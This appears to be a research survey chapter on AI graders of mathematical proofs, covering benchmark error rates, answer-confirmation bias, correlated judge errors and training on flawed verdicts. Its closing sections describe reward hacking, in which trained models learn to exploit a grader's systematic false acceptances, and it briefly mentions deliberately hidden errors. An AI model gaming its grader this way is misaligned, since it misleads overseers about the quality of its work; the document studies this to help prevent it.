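### Acceptance and rejection on AdvancedMathBench

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) directly measured how often graders accept and reject proofs in university mathematics. Its grading part has 888 proofs written by AI models, for problems from sources such as undergraduate courses, textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams. The researchers removed proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones that a smaller model judged inconsistently over repeated attempts, so graders would probably do better on an ordinary mix of proofs.

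Experts with doctoral-level training annotated every proof for fatal and recoverable errors. A fatal error breaks the argument, while a recoverable error, such as a slip in notation, needs only a small correction. The experts continued past recoverable errors because the first mistake in a proof is often not the one that matters. A proof counts as valid only if it has no errors of either kind.

One of the proofs is meant to show that, among all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, and step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest. That conclusion is a fatal error because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. (By the same reasoning, 1 would be the largest whole number, because for any whole number n greater than 1, n² is larger.) Step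 5 also mixes up two sign conventions, but that error is recoverable. A grader that noticed only the sign error would correctly reject the proof, but for the wrong reason. If the model that wrote the proof then fixed the sign, the grader would have no objection left.

Kong and colleagues therefore gave each grader two scores. The first covers only the verdict. For the second, another model, gpt-oss-120b, compares the grader's stated reasons with the experts' notes. A rejection gets full credit if it identifies all the relevant errors and adds no significant false ones. It gets 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but is incomplete or contains minor false objections, and 0.5 if it misses the fatal error or matches the notes poorly. A wrong verdict gets 0. People agreed with 96.7% of gpt-oss-120b's assessments. The same model rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs when it graded them itself,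 so comparing a review with experts' notes is evidently much easier than reviewing a proof.

The graders saw only the problem and the proof. The last column applies the formula for the share of accepted work that is sound, assuming 40% of submitted proofs are valid.

| Grader | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs | Rejection score with reasons | Acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
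| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5-high | 78.4% | 73.8% | 53.6 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 64% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 51.5 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 50.3 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 51% |
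| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 51% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 30.7 | 51% |

If 400 of 1,000 proofs were valid, GPT-5.5-xhigh would accept 316 of them and 160 of the invalid ones, so about 66% of its acceptances would be right. Claude Opus 4.8 would accept nearly all the valid proofs but also 373 invalid ones, so its acceptance would raise the chance that a proof is valid only from 40% to 51%. But 94% of its rejections would be right, compared with 84% for GPT-5.5-xhigh. Claude Opus 4.8, the more lenient grader, is therefore better for discarding invalid proofs without losing many valid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh is better for deciding which proofs to believe, although about 34% of the proofs it accepts would be invalid, which is too many for most purposes.

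The strict standard makes the graders look somewhat worse than they are. Kong and colleagues classified 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh had accepted, and in 11 the only error was a wrong reference to an earlier step or lemma. But the error was an unjustified leap in 51 and an incomplete argument in 14. The model also rejected 95 valid proofs and was too strict on 94 of them, often because it objected to the omission of steps that mathematicians normally leave out.

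The graders' average score for rejecting invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points when their reasons were also scored. A rejection with poor reasons still gets half credit, so this drop is not the share of rejections made for wrong reasons. The graders rejected 57.5% of invalid proofs on average, and anywhere from none to about 43% of those rejections could have missed the main error, depending on how the lost credit was distributed. The drop varied widely between models. Opus 4.8 lost only 2.9 points, so its reasons were usually good when it rejected a proof, while GPT-5.5-high lost 20.2 points.

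Models that write better proofs tend to be better at rejecting bad ones. On 31 problems with data on both proof-writing and grading, the rank correlation between proof-writing and the rejection score with reasons was 0.78. The correlation between proof-writing and acceptance of valid proofs was −0.49, because the best provers were also among the harshest graders.

### Requiring every pass to accept

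Since graders accept too many invalid proofs, one remedy is to run the grader several times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. If the runs erred independently, this would almost eliminate false acceptances. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts an invalid proof 26.7% of the time, so eight independent runs would all accept one with probability 0.267⁸, or about 1 in 39,000. But the grader accepts a valid proof 78.9% of the time, so all eight runs would accept one with probability 0.789⁸, or 15%. The rule would therefore reject 85% of valid proofs.

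Kong and colleagues used this rule in their own grader, trained from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and tested it on 94 proofs kept out of the training data. Each row of the table adds to the one above, except that the reward for good reasons replaces the reward for correct verdicts.

| Stage of the grader | Accepts valid proofs | Rejects invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts | 65.5% | 67.3% |
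| Rewarded for good reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More expert-annotated proofs, mostly invalid | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| About 1,200 repaired, valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| All eight passes must accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the grader for good reasons also made its verdicts more accurate. The additional annotated proofs made the grader reject too often, and the repaired proofs corrected this. On the same 94 proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted 63.2% of the valid ones and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones.

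The final rule had much less effect than it would have had if the eight passes made independent errors. Independent errors would have cut acceptance of valid proofs from 81.4% to 19% and nearly eliminated false acceptances. Instead, acceptance of valid proofs fell only to 79.4%, and false acceptances fell from 23% to 15%. The passes must have agreed most of the time, including when they were wrong, so the rule rejected few additional valid proofs but also left most false acceptances in place. If 40% of submitted proofs are valid, the rule raises the share of accepted proofs that are valid from 70% to 78%.

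These results call for some caution because the two-point loss in acceptance amounts to fewer than two of the 94 proofs. The trained grader also receives a reference solution. Its training data came from the benchmark's own problems, so the test shows that it can grade new proofs for those problems, but not necessarily proofs for new problems.

The researchers use this grader to score models on the benchmark's 245 proof-writing problems, so its errors affect the scores. GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems. If the grader accepts 79.4% of valid proofs and 15% of invalid ones, about 77% of the model's proofs were valid. The true figure is probably between 64.5% and 77%, because the grader's error rates were measured on proofs chosen for being hard to judge.

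A less strict rule than unanimity is to accept a proof when most passes accept it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, combined twelve passes and required eight acceptances. If errors were independent and occurred at GPT-5.5-xhigh's rates, this rule would accept 91% of valid proofs and 0.4% of invalid ones, which is far better than unanimity. But passes with the same instructions tend to make the same mistakes, so Naik and colleagues varied the instructions. Five passes used a general grading prompt, and the other seven each used a specialised one, such as a prompt to check how the proof applies theorems.

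They looked for such prompts after studying how graders miss errors. Sometimes a grader repeated the flawed argument and approved it. At other times it silently filled a gap with its own argument and passed the proof. One of the prompts they found uses this tendency by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial.

On ProofBench, the combination raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the acceptance rate on valid proofs and the rejection rate on invalid ones.) The combination also made verdicts more stable, with three runs on the same proof agreeing 92.0% of the time, up from 76.8%. Prompt wording matters even for strong models. Instructing GPT-5.2 to check every step strictly made it reject so many correct proofs that its balanced accuracy fell by 27.3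 points.

### Graders tested since July 2026

Newer models appear to be better graders than those in the July table, although no one has tested both groups on the same proofs under the same conditions. In the October tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 had a balanced accuracy of 85.4% on IMO-GradingBench, whose proofs come from human-graded attempts at 30 olympiad problems. GPT-5.5-xhigh's figures on AdvancedMathBench average 76.1%. About 30% of the olympiad proofs are fully correct, so if Fable 5.1 erred equally often in both directions, about 29% of the proofs it accepted would be flawed.

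Assigning partial marks is harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors, each intended to lower the mark by a certain number of points. Experts marked the resulting 48 solutions. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences most and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The kappa between two experts was 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with a reference solution, a marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 runs. The models were not the newest, and with only six problems, one difficult marking scheme could noticeably affect the results.

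Inserted errors may be especially hard to spot because the surrounding text comes from a correct solution and lacks the usual signs of a bad proof, such as confused writing or an implausible strategy. An error that a capable model made deliberately could be hard to spot for the same reason, but the study did not test this.

Ospanov and colleagues also built a grader called MABGrader. For each mark from 0 to 7, a model writes the best case for that mark. The same model then rates how fair each case is, returning more often to the promising ones. Compared with ProofGrader's instructions and a majority vote, this raised agreement with the experts by 26.4% on average across four models. All of the gain came from the weaker graders, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts, stayed at 0.66.

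MABGrader needs a reference solution and a marking scheme because it justifies each mark by comparing the proof with them. When the researchers withheld both from the models in the main comparison, the highest agreement with the experts was 0.53.

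## Why AI graders accept invalid reasoning

Most AI graders err by accepting too much, though Gupta and Joshi cite one exception, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. One possible reason for the leniency is that a capable grader can solve the problem itself and may not check the steps carefully when the answer matches its own.

### Damaged solutions with right answers

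Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. They made these by damaging correct solutions to grade-school and competition problems in four ways.

| Damage | What the researchers did | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question, so the solution uses information that the question doesn't give | 258 |
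| Shuffled steps | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing step | Removed an essential step | 228 |
| Circular argument | Had a language model rewrite the solution so that it asserts the answer instead of deriving it | 256 |

The Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset contains 1,001 solutions that reach the correct answer through invalid reasoning, so a grader that only compares answers will pass all of them. The researchers also prepared two control sets of 861 solutions each, one with correct solutions and the other with solutions that have both flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. Comparing answers gives the right verdict on both control sets.

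Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3. A flawless solution should get 3, and any lower mark on a flawed one counted as detecting the flaw. Graders had instructions to judge the reasoning strictly. The instructions included six marked examples, one of them a shuffled solution that has the right answer but deserves only 1.

All nine AI models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the correct solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did worse at detecting the damaged solutions. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, detected only 25.2% of them, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%.

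If a grader gives full marks to 95% of sound solutions, a full mark from GPT-5 only doubles the odds that a solution with the right answer is sound. A full mark from Claude Fable 5 multiplies them by nearly six. (These factors apply to this mixture of flaws, and real solutions will contain a different one.)

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 American adults, who solved and graded grade-school problems under the same marking instructions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and detected 74.5% of the damaged solutions, a gap of 6.3 percentage points. GPT-5's gap was at least 43 points. The participants spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading damaged solutions than when solving problems.

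People's gap is small partly because they were worse at solving the problems. Claude Fable 5 had a larger gap but detected more of the damaged solutions, even though its test included competition problems that the people never saw. People also marked down 17% of the correct solutions, so a full mark from a person multiplied the odds that a solution was sound by about 3.3, more than a full mark from GPT-5 did but less than one from Claude Fable 5.

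### The matchbox cars

Sun and colleagues attribute to answer confirmation bias much of the models' failure. A grader with this bias overlooks or excuses bad reasoning because the answer is right. In one of their examples, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the question is how many trucks he has. An ordinary solution is to let t be the number of trucks and solve t + 2t = 60, which gives t = 20.

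The damaged solution leaves out this equation and relies instead on an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". The reasons given for why there must be 20 trucks are that 20 completes the set of 60 when doubled to represent the cars, and that with any other number of trucks, this would not be the collection in the question.

GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. Its explanation credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote. The model then solved the equation, confirmed that 20 + 40 = 60, and dismissed the invented principles as unnecessary but harmless.

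This verdict has some justification, because the remark about doubling 20 is true and easy to check, and guessing a number and confirming that it fits is a legitimate way to find an answer. But the student neither checked the guess nor showed why no other number would work. GPT-6 Astra did both for the student, so the full mark shows only that GPT-6 Astra can solve the problem.

### Three kinds of evidence for the bias

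The researchers first had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the reasoning that graders wrote before giving their marks, or a summary of it where the developer does not release the full text. On the damaged solutions, graders often solved the problem themselves and then either missed the flaw or made up a justification for it. Such justifications largely disappeared when the answer was wrong.

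Haiku's labels agreed with a person's in only about three-quarters of 100 cases. Its instructions also defined "independent solving" as solving the problem first and then glossing over the student's steps, so the bias the researchers were looking for was partly built into the label. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that a grader's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

They therefore examined the activations of four models with public weights. (Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text.) They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish correct solutions that the model had accepted from damaged ones that it had rejected. For OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new examples of these two kinds, but fewer than half of the damaged solutions that the model had accepted. The researchers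 conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of invalid reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the validity of the reasoning, because the verdict was always correct in its training examples. It would then fail whenever the verdict was wrong.

A second probe, trained on all the cases, avoids this problem. Overall, it still did little better than chance on the accepted damaged solutions, but its results varied greatly with the kind of damage. The table shows how often GPT-oss-20B and this probe identified each kind as invalid.

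| Damage | GPT-oss-20B's verdict | Probe on its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |

The model accepted most shuffled solutions, even though its activations usually contained enough information to identify them. It may have detected the disorder as a flaw and accepted the solutions anyway, or it may have registered the order of the steps without treating it as a flaw. When premises were missing, the probe did no better than the model, which suggests that the model often failed to detect the omission.

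The third experiment tested whether the right answer causes the verdict. The researchers took damaged solutions that a model had accepted and raised the final answer by one, for example from 9 to 10. They recorded the model's activations at the position of the wrong answer, then inserted them while the model graded the solution with the right answer. The table shows how often this insertion changed the verdict from "correct" to "incorrect", and how often altering the answer in the text did.

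| Model | Wrong answer in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly influences the verdict, at similar rates for all four kinds of damage. But a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway, so a changed verdict doesn't show that the model detected the bad reasoning. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B first accepted an empty argument about simplifying an expression. After the swap, it rejected the argument because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. The quoted explanation does not mention the missing derivation, and a grader that had detected no flaw in the reasoning would also have rejected the solution for its wrong coefficient.

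Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions when both the reasoning and the answer in the text were wrong. After one swap, GPT-oss-20B labeled an explanation unclear but accepted it on the grounds that the answer was correct, even though the swap had made the answer wrong.

These experiments are good evidence that right answers are a major reason the models accept damaged solutions. They don't show whether a right answer keeps a model from detecting a flaw or leads it to treat the flaw as too minor to penalise. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on final answers produces the bias, but did not compare models trained in different ways.

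### Flaws and omissions

Some of the damaged solutions may not deserve a lower mark. In another problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. The damaged solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, omitting the step 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission, attributed it to the student doing the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks, as many teachers would.

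All nine models did poorly at spotting missing steps, and people were close to chance. The marking instructions may be partly responsible, since they list "logical leaps" as a fault but none of the six examples shows one. On university proofs, GPT-5.5-xhigh made the opposite error, often rejecting valid proofs for leaving out routine steps. How much a solution may omit depends on its readers, so a grader can't judge omissions correctly unless someone tells it who the readers are.

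Brevity can't explain the other failures. The instructions explicitly require a low mark for a shuffled solution, yet GPT-5.4 called the scrambled order of one solution "not ideal" and gave it a 3. A patient reader could still put those steps back in order, so the clearest test is a solution with a missing premise, which depends on a fact that appears nowhere in the question. GPT-oss-20B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B failed to reject between 27% and 37% of these solutions.

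About half of the damaged solutions were to grade-school problems, but the models did worse on the competition problems, so the failures are not limited to trivial arithmetic. Since every model could solve nearly all the original problems, the study can't show how strong the bias is when a grader cannot find the answer itself.

Step scorers have a similar weakness, even though their developers train them to judge individual steps. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model built to make judgments. These four detected 69.5% to 93.8% of the solutions with wrong answers but only 41.6% to 67.8% of the damaged ones. A seven-billion-parameter step scorer from the Qwen team did best on damaged solutions, detecting 91% of the circular arguments and 49% of the missing steps.

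Graders that score steps one at a time tend to miss gaps in the reasoning. The researchers suspect that this gets worse when the training label for a step depends on whether a model continuing from it reaches the right answer. A model that is better at solving problems will more often fill in a missing step and still reach the right answer.

### Credit for the parts of a failed proof

Many proof problems have no final answer to confirm, so AI graders' leniency on them needs another explanation. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with experts on 272 university problems in ten areas of mathematics. Five AI models attempted each problem. Seven AI graders and 48 experts with doctoral-level training scored the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Two experts scored each problem's proofs where possible, and a third settled disagreements.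 The experts spent more than 1,000 hours in total and passed 67.7% of the proofs.

The first two columns below show each grader's measured pass rate and false-acceptance rate. The last column follows from those figures and the experts' pass rate.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Failing proofs accepted | Passes that experts would confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 82% |
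| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 73% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It accepted about 40% of the failing proofs and rejected 12.3% of the good ones. A developer who compared only pass rates would have thought it nearly as strict as the experts. Llama 4 Maverick's verdicts added very little information, since 73% of the proofs it passed were good, compared with 67.7% of all the proofs. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer graders may do better.

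According to Gonzalez and colleagues, experts penalised missing assumptions, false premises and steps that did not follow, while AI graders often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. For example, the proofs for one problem about arbitrary graphs assumed the graph was finite so that an induction would end. Such a proof can be mostly correct for finite graphs, but it doesn't prove the theorem. The experts typically deducted half to three-quarters of the credit when a proof assumed finiteness or skipped a central derivation.

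The graders were not lenient in every subject. Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' in combinatorics. Grok 4's scores in complex analysis averaged 0.15 below the experts', probably because AI graders penalised steps that experts consider routine. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) also found systematic disagreement between an AI grader and experts, especially on long-winded or nearly complete proofs, but it had only 11 proof problems, and some pairs of experts agreed only moderately with each other. Gupta and Joshi report that superficial text can also sway some graders.

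Stricter instructions did not bring GPT-5.2 Pro's scores closer to the experts'. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave the model a second marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its scores and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that detailed instructions have little effect. However, the experts had marked the proofs under the first scheme, so there was no strong reason to expect better agreement under the second. In *ProofBench*, o3 made fewer errors with a marking scheme than without one.

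A marking scheme that awards points for each part of a proof separately can also lead a grader to give too much credit. Ospanov and colleagues found this when they gave AI graders olympiad proofs with deliberately inserted errors. When an error was in a proof's foundation, the parts that depended on it should also have lost points, but the graders often deducted points only for the foundation.

In one such problem, people have to share cupcakes arranged in a circle. The standard proof uses a graph linking people to groups of neighbouring cupcakes, then applies Hall's theorem, which gives a condition for matching every person with a different group. The damaged proof links people to individual cupcakes instead, so applying the theorem proves nothing useful. The expert mark was 0 out of 7. Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the faulty graph but gave full credit for the theorem and the rest of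 the argument. Its most common mark in 16 attempts was 6.

Three other models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, made smaller grading errors on average without the reference solution and marking scheme. For example, Kimi-K2.5 graded another proof of the cupcake problem that also deserved 0. When it saw only the problem and the proof, it gave an average score of 0.69 out of 7 and listed six major faults, including the faulty graph. With the marking scheme and reference solution, it gave the same proof 7 every time and called the graph "a viable reformulation". It had apparently checked whether the proof contained something resembling each item in the scheme, but not whether those parts of the proof were correct.

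Ospanov and colleagues report that stronger graders, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, count an error against the later items that rest on it. Their grading method, MABGrader, also helps by making the model write an argument for every possible mark. It gave a 0 to the cupcake proof that Gemini had marked 6, based on the argument that a valid theorem earns nothing when applied to the wrong graph.

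### Why several graders help less than expected

Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts by the same model tends to preserve its biases. In the Olympiad study, Gemini 3 Pro's marks were too high by an average of 1.35 points in a single attempt and 1.38 points by majority vote over 16 attempts. All 16 votes agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs. The researchers had set the model to vary its output very little, so more varied votes might have helped somewhat, but not if they were equally lenient.

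Using different models should help more, provided that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models had to decide for 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label was the most common answer among 100 people. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth about

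effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges would count as nine independent votes if their errors were uncorrelated, and as one if they always erred together. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Five of the judges would provide just under two. As the panel grows, the number approaches 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with the same correlation would count as fewer than three independent ones.

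The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli's simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94%. On two other sets of language questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test. If the judges had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time.

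Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and the most common human answer may sometimes be debatable or wrong. If it is, good judges will all disagree with it, just as strong models disagree with a wrong answer key. The true correlation could therefore be lower than 0.391. But on a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the judges were still worth only about two independent votes.

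Graders also share mistakes on proofs, which Kohli did not test. Requiring all eight passes of the AdvancedMathBench grader to accept a proof removed only about a third of its false acceptances. If three graders each accepted 30% of invalid proofs and their errors were independent, all three would accept only 2.7% of invalid proofs. But suppose 20% of invalid proofs contain a flaw that every grader overlooks, and each grader independently accepts one in eight of the rest. Each grader still accepts 30% of invalid proofs, but all three accept about 20%. Adding more graders can't reduce this figure below 20%.

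Giving more weight to better judges didn't help much either. The standard methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that models the correlations beat majority voting on most benchmarks, and they consider the question open. But combining votes can't reveal a flaw that none of the graders noticed. All nine models in Sun and colleagues' study, which came from four companies, did poorly on solutions with a missing step.

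## Training a model on a grader's verdicts

A flawed grader produces wrong benchmark scores. If developers also train a model on the grader's verdicts, the model may learn to write more of whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

### From a verdict to a reward

Developers commonly use the method described earlier, which gives each response in a group a reward of 1 or 0 and reinforces those above the group's average. Its usual form, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards to get the response's "advantage".

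Suppose the checker accepts two of eight responses. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of 1.73 and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.58. If the checker accepts six of the eight, each accepted response has an advantage of 0.58. An accepted response therefore has more influence on training when the problem is hard, which helps the model learn from its successes. But a wrongly accepted response also does more harm on a hard problem, where it may be the only one accepted in its group.

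If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens often. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset, and still got none on 39.9% after one round of training. A grader that gives partial credit could provide a signal on such problems.

### The signal factor J

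A right response earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-rejection rate. A wrong response earns the false-acceptance rate. The difference between the two is

J = 1 − (false-acceptance rate) − (false-rejection rate)

A perfect checker has J = 1, so a checker's errors shrink the difference between right and wrong responses by the factor J. (J is the same as a − b in the earlier theorem about training on answers, with right answers instead of valid reasoning as the standard.)

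Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500.

| Checker | False acceptances | False rejections | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to the speed of learning. In their simplest model, the share p of right responses to a problem changes at the rate

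dp/dt = η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When half of the responses are right, J/σ is 2.0 for a perfect checker, 1.8 for the rule-based checker and 1.0 for the language model. At that point, the language model would train the other model about half as fast as a perfect checker would. The last factor makes learning slow when nearly all responses are wrong, and impossible when all of them are.

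According to this formula, any checker with J above zero eventually brings the model to full accuracy. At J = 0 the model drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. When Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with randomly corrupted verdicts, the switch from improvement to decline did occur at J = 0.

The formula describes what happens eventually, but real training stops long before then. In Gupta and Joshi's runs with J = 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0% when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. False acceptances therefore reduced accuracy somewhat more, a difference that J doesn't capture. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computation makes up for random errors, and found that a gap in accuracy remained even when the model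 wrote many more responses to each problem. This doesn't quite refute the formula, which is about longer training rather than more responses per problem.

Developers who know a checker's error rates can adjust the rewards to account for its errors. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the rates from a small labelled sample. The correction assumes that J is positive and that errors depend only on whether a response is right.

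### Errors that a model can learn to produce

J measures a checker's errors on a model's current responses, which training changes. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right responses and 5% of most wrong ones, but always accepts one unusual kind of wrong response, which makes up 1% of the wrong ones. The overall false-acceptance rate is about 6%, so J is 0.84 and training should go well. But the unusual kind earns an average reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for right responses, so training reinforces it most, like the recalled answers in the earlier example. Once it makes up nearly all the wrong responses, the false-acceptance rate approaches 100% and J falls to about −0.1.

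In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call errors random if they depend only on whether the response is right, and systematic if they depend on some other property of the problem or the response. A false acceptance is exploitable if the model can produce the relevant property often enough for training to reinforce it. They compared these kinds of error on long sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the true answer. They added errors to a perfect checker, trained two models with each version, and tested the models on 500 new sums.

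| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random, accepting half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random, rejecting half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Exploitable, through a habit compatible with correct work | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Exploitable, through a habit that goes with bad work | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the two models got 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums right. Both kinds of random error have J = 0.5, and they reduced final accuracy by 1.5 to 13.5 points. The exploitable errors reduced it far more. In the milder case, the model learned the habit and the checker accepted nearly everything, so rewards differed too little to learn much from and accuracy stopped rising. In the other case, training reinforced a method that produced wrong answers, and both models ended up much less accurate than before training.

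The checker's initial error rate did not predict how training turned out. In one case, removing half of an error pattern made training go worse, even though the checker made strictly fewer mistakes, because the remaining errors all pushed the model's answers in one direction. The outcome depended more on how common the habit was at the start and whether responses that showed it were better or worse than average. Systematic false rejections were less harmful because the models learned to write answers in a form the checker accepted.

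Using a perfect checker on every tenth training step recovered most of the accuracy lost in the milder case, but preventing collapse required one on every second step. The task was simple and the errors were artificial, though the same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

Graders in actual use have exploitable errors too. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small model using an existing step scorer as the only source of reward. The reward for each response was the product of its step scores. The trained model solved 31.2% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 71.1% for the same model trained on the answer key. On a set of hard problems, the scorer's reward rose quickly during training while the share of right answers stayed nearly flat. The scorer gave the trained model's responses an average of 0.51, but a second step scorer not used in training gave them 0.03, so the model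 had evidently learned to get high scores from the first scorer in particular.

A larger, seven-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy under the same training (92.0% against 92.3%), and the paper does not explain why. The small model's results also depended on the scorer. It solved 14.2% of MATH-500 when trained on the first scorer's verdicts, 36.2% when trained on the second's, and 39.8% when trained on the answer key.

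A general-purpose grader can fail in the same way. When *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a small language model instead of the answer key to grade GSM8K answers, the grader's scores climbed sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. Penalties that limited how the trained model could change kept the scores closer to accuracy.

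### Which errors a model finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a grader's flaws a model would exploit first. For each flaw, they multiplied how often the model already wrote responses that exploited it by how often the grader accepted those responses. In all 12 of their main runs in which the model exploited a flaw, it first exploited the one with the highest product. Acceptance rate alone predicted the first flaw in only six. All 12 runs used hard problems, where a wrongly accepted response has a large advantage.

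A grader's accuracy in ordinary tests was a poor guide to whether the model in training would exploit it. One grader was 97.9% accurate, yet the model in training exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that this grader was built from was only 93.3% accurate as a grader, but the model in training exploited it in just one of three runs.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the exploits in the model's earlier training, because the model almost never produced them unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses). Without this preparation, it found none of the flaws within 300 steps. So a grader can have serious flaws that a small model doesn't find in a short run, though longer training or a more capable model might find them.

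Weak test suites can also be less harmful in training than their error rates suggest. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 small Python tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about 105 generated tests per task. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.20 points ahead. At 95% confidence, that gap was no more than 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results.

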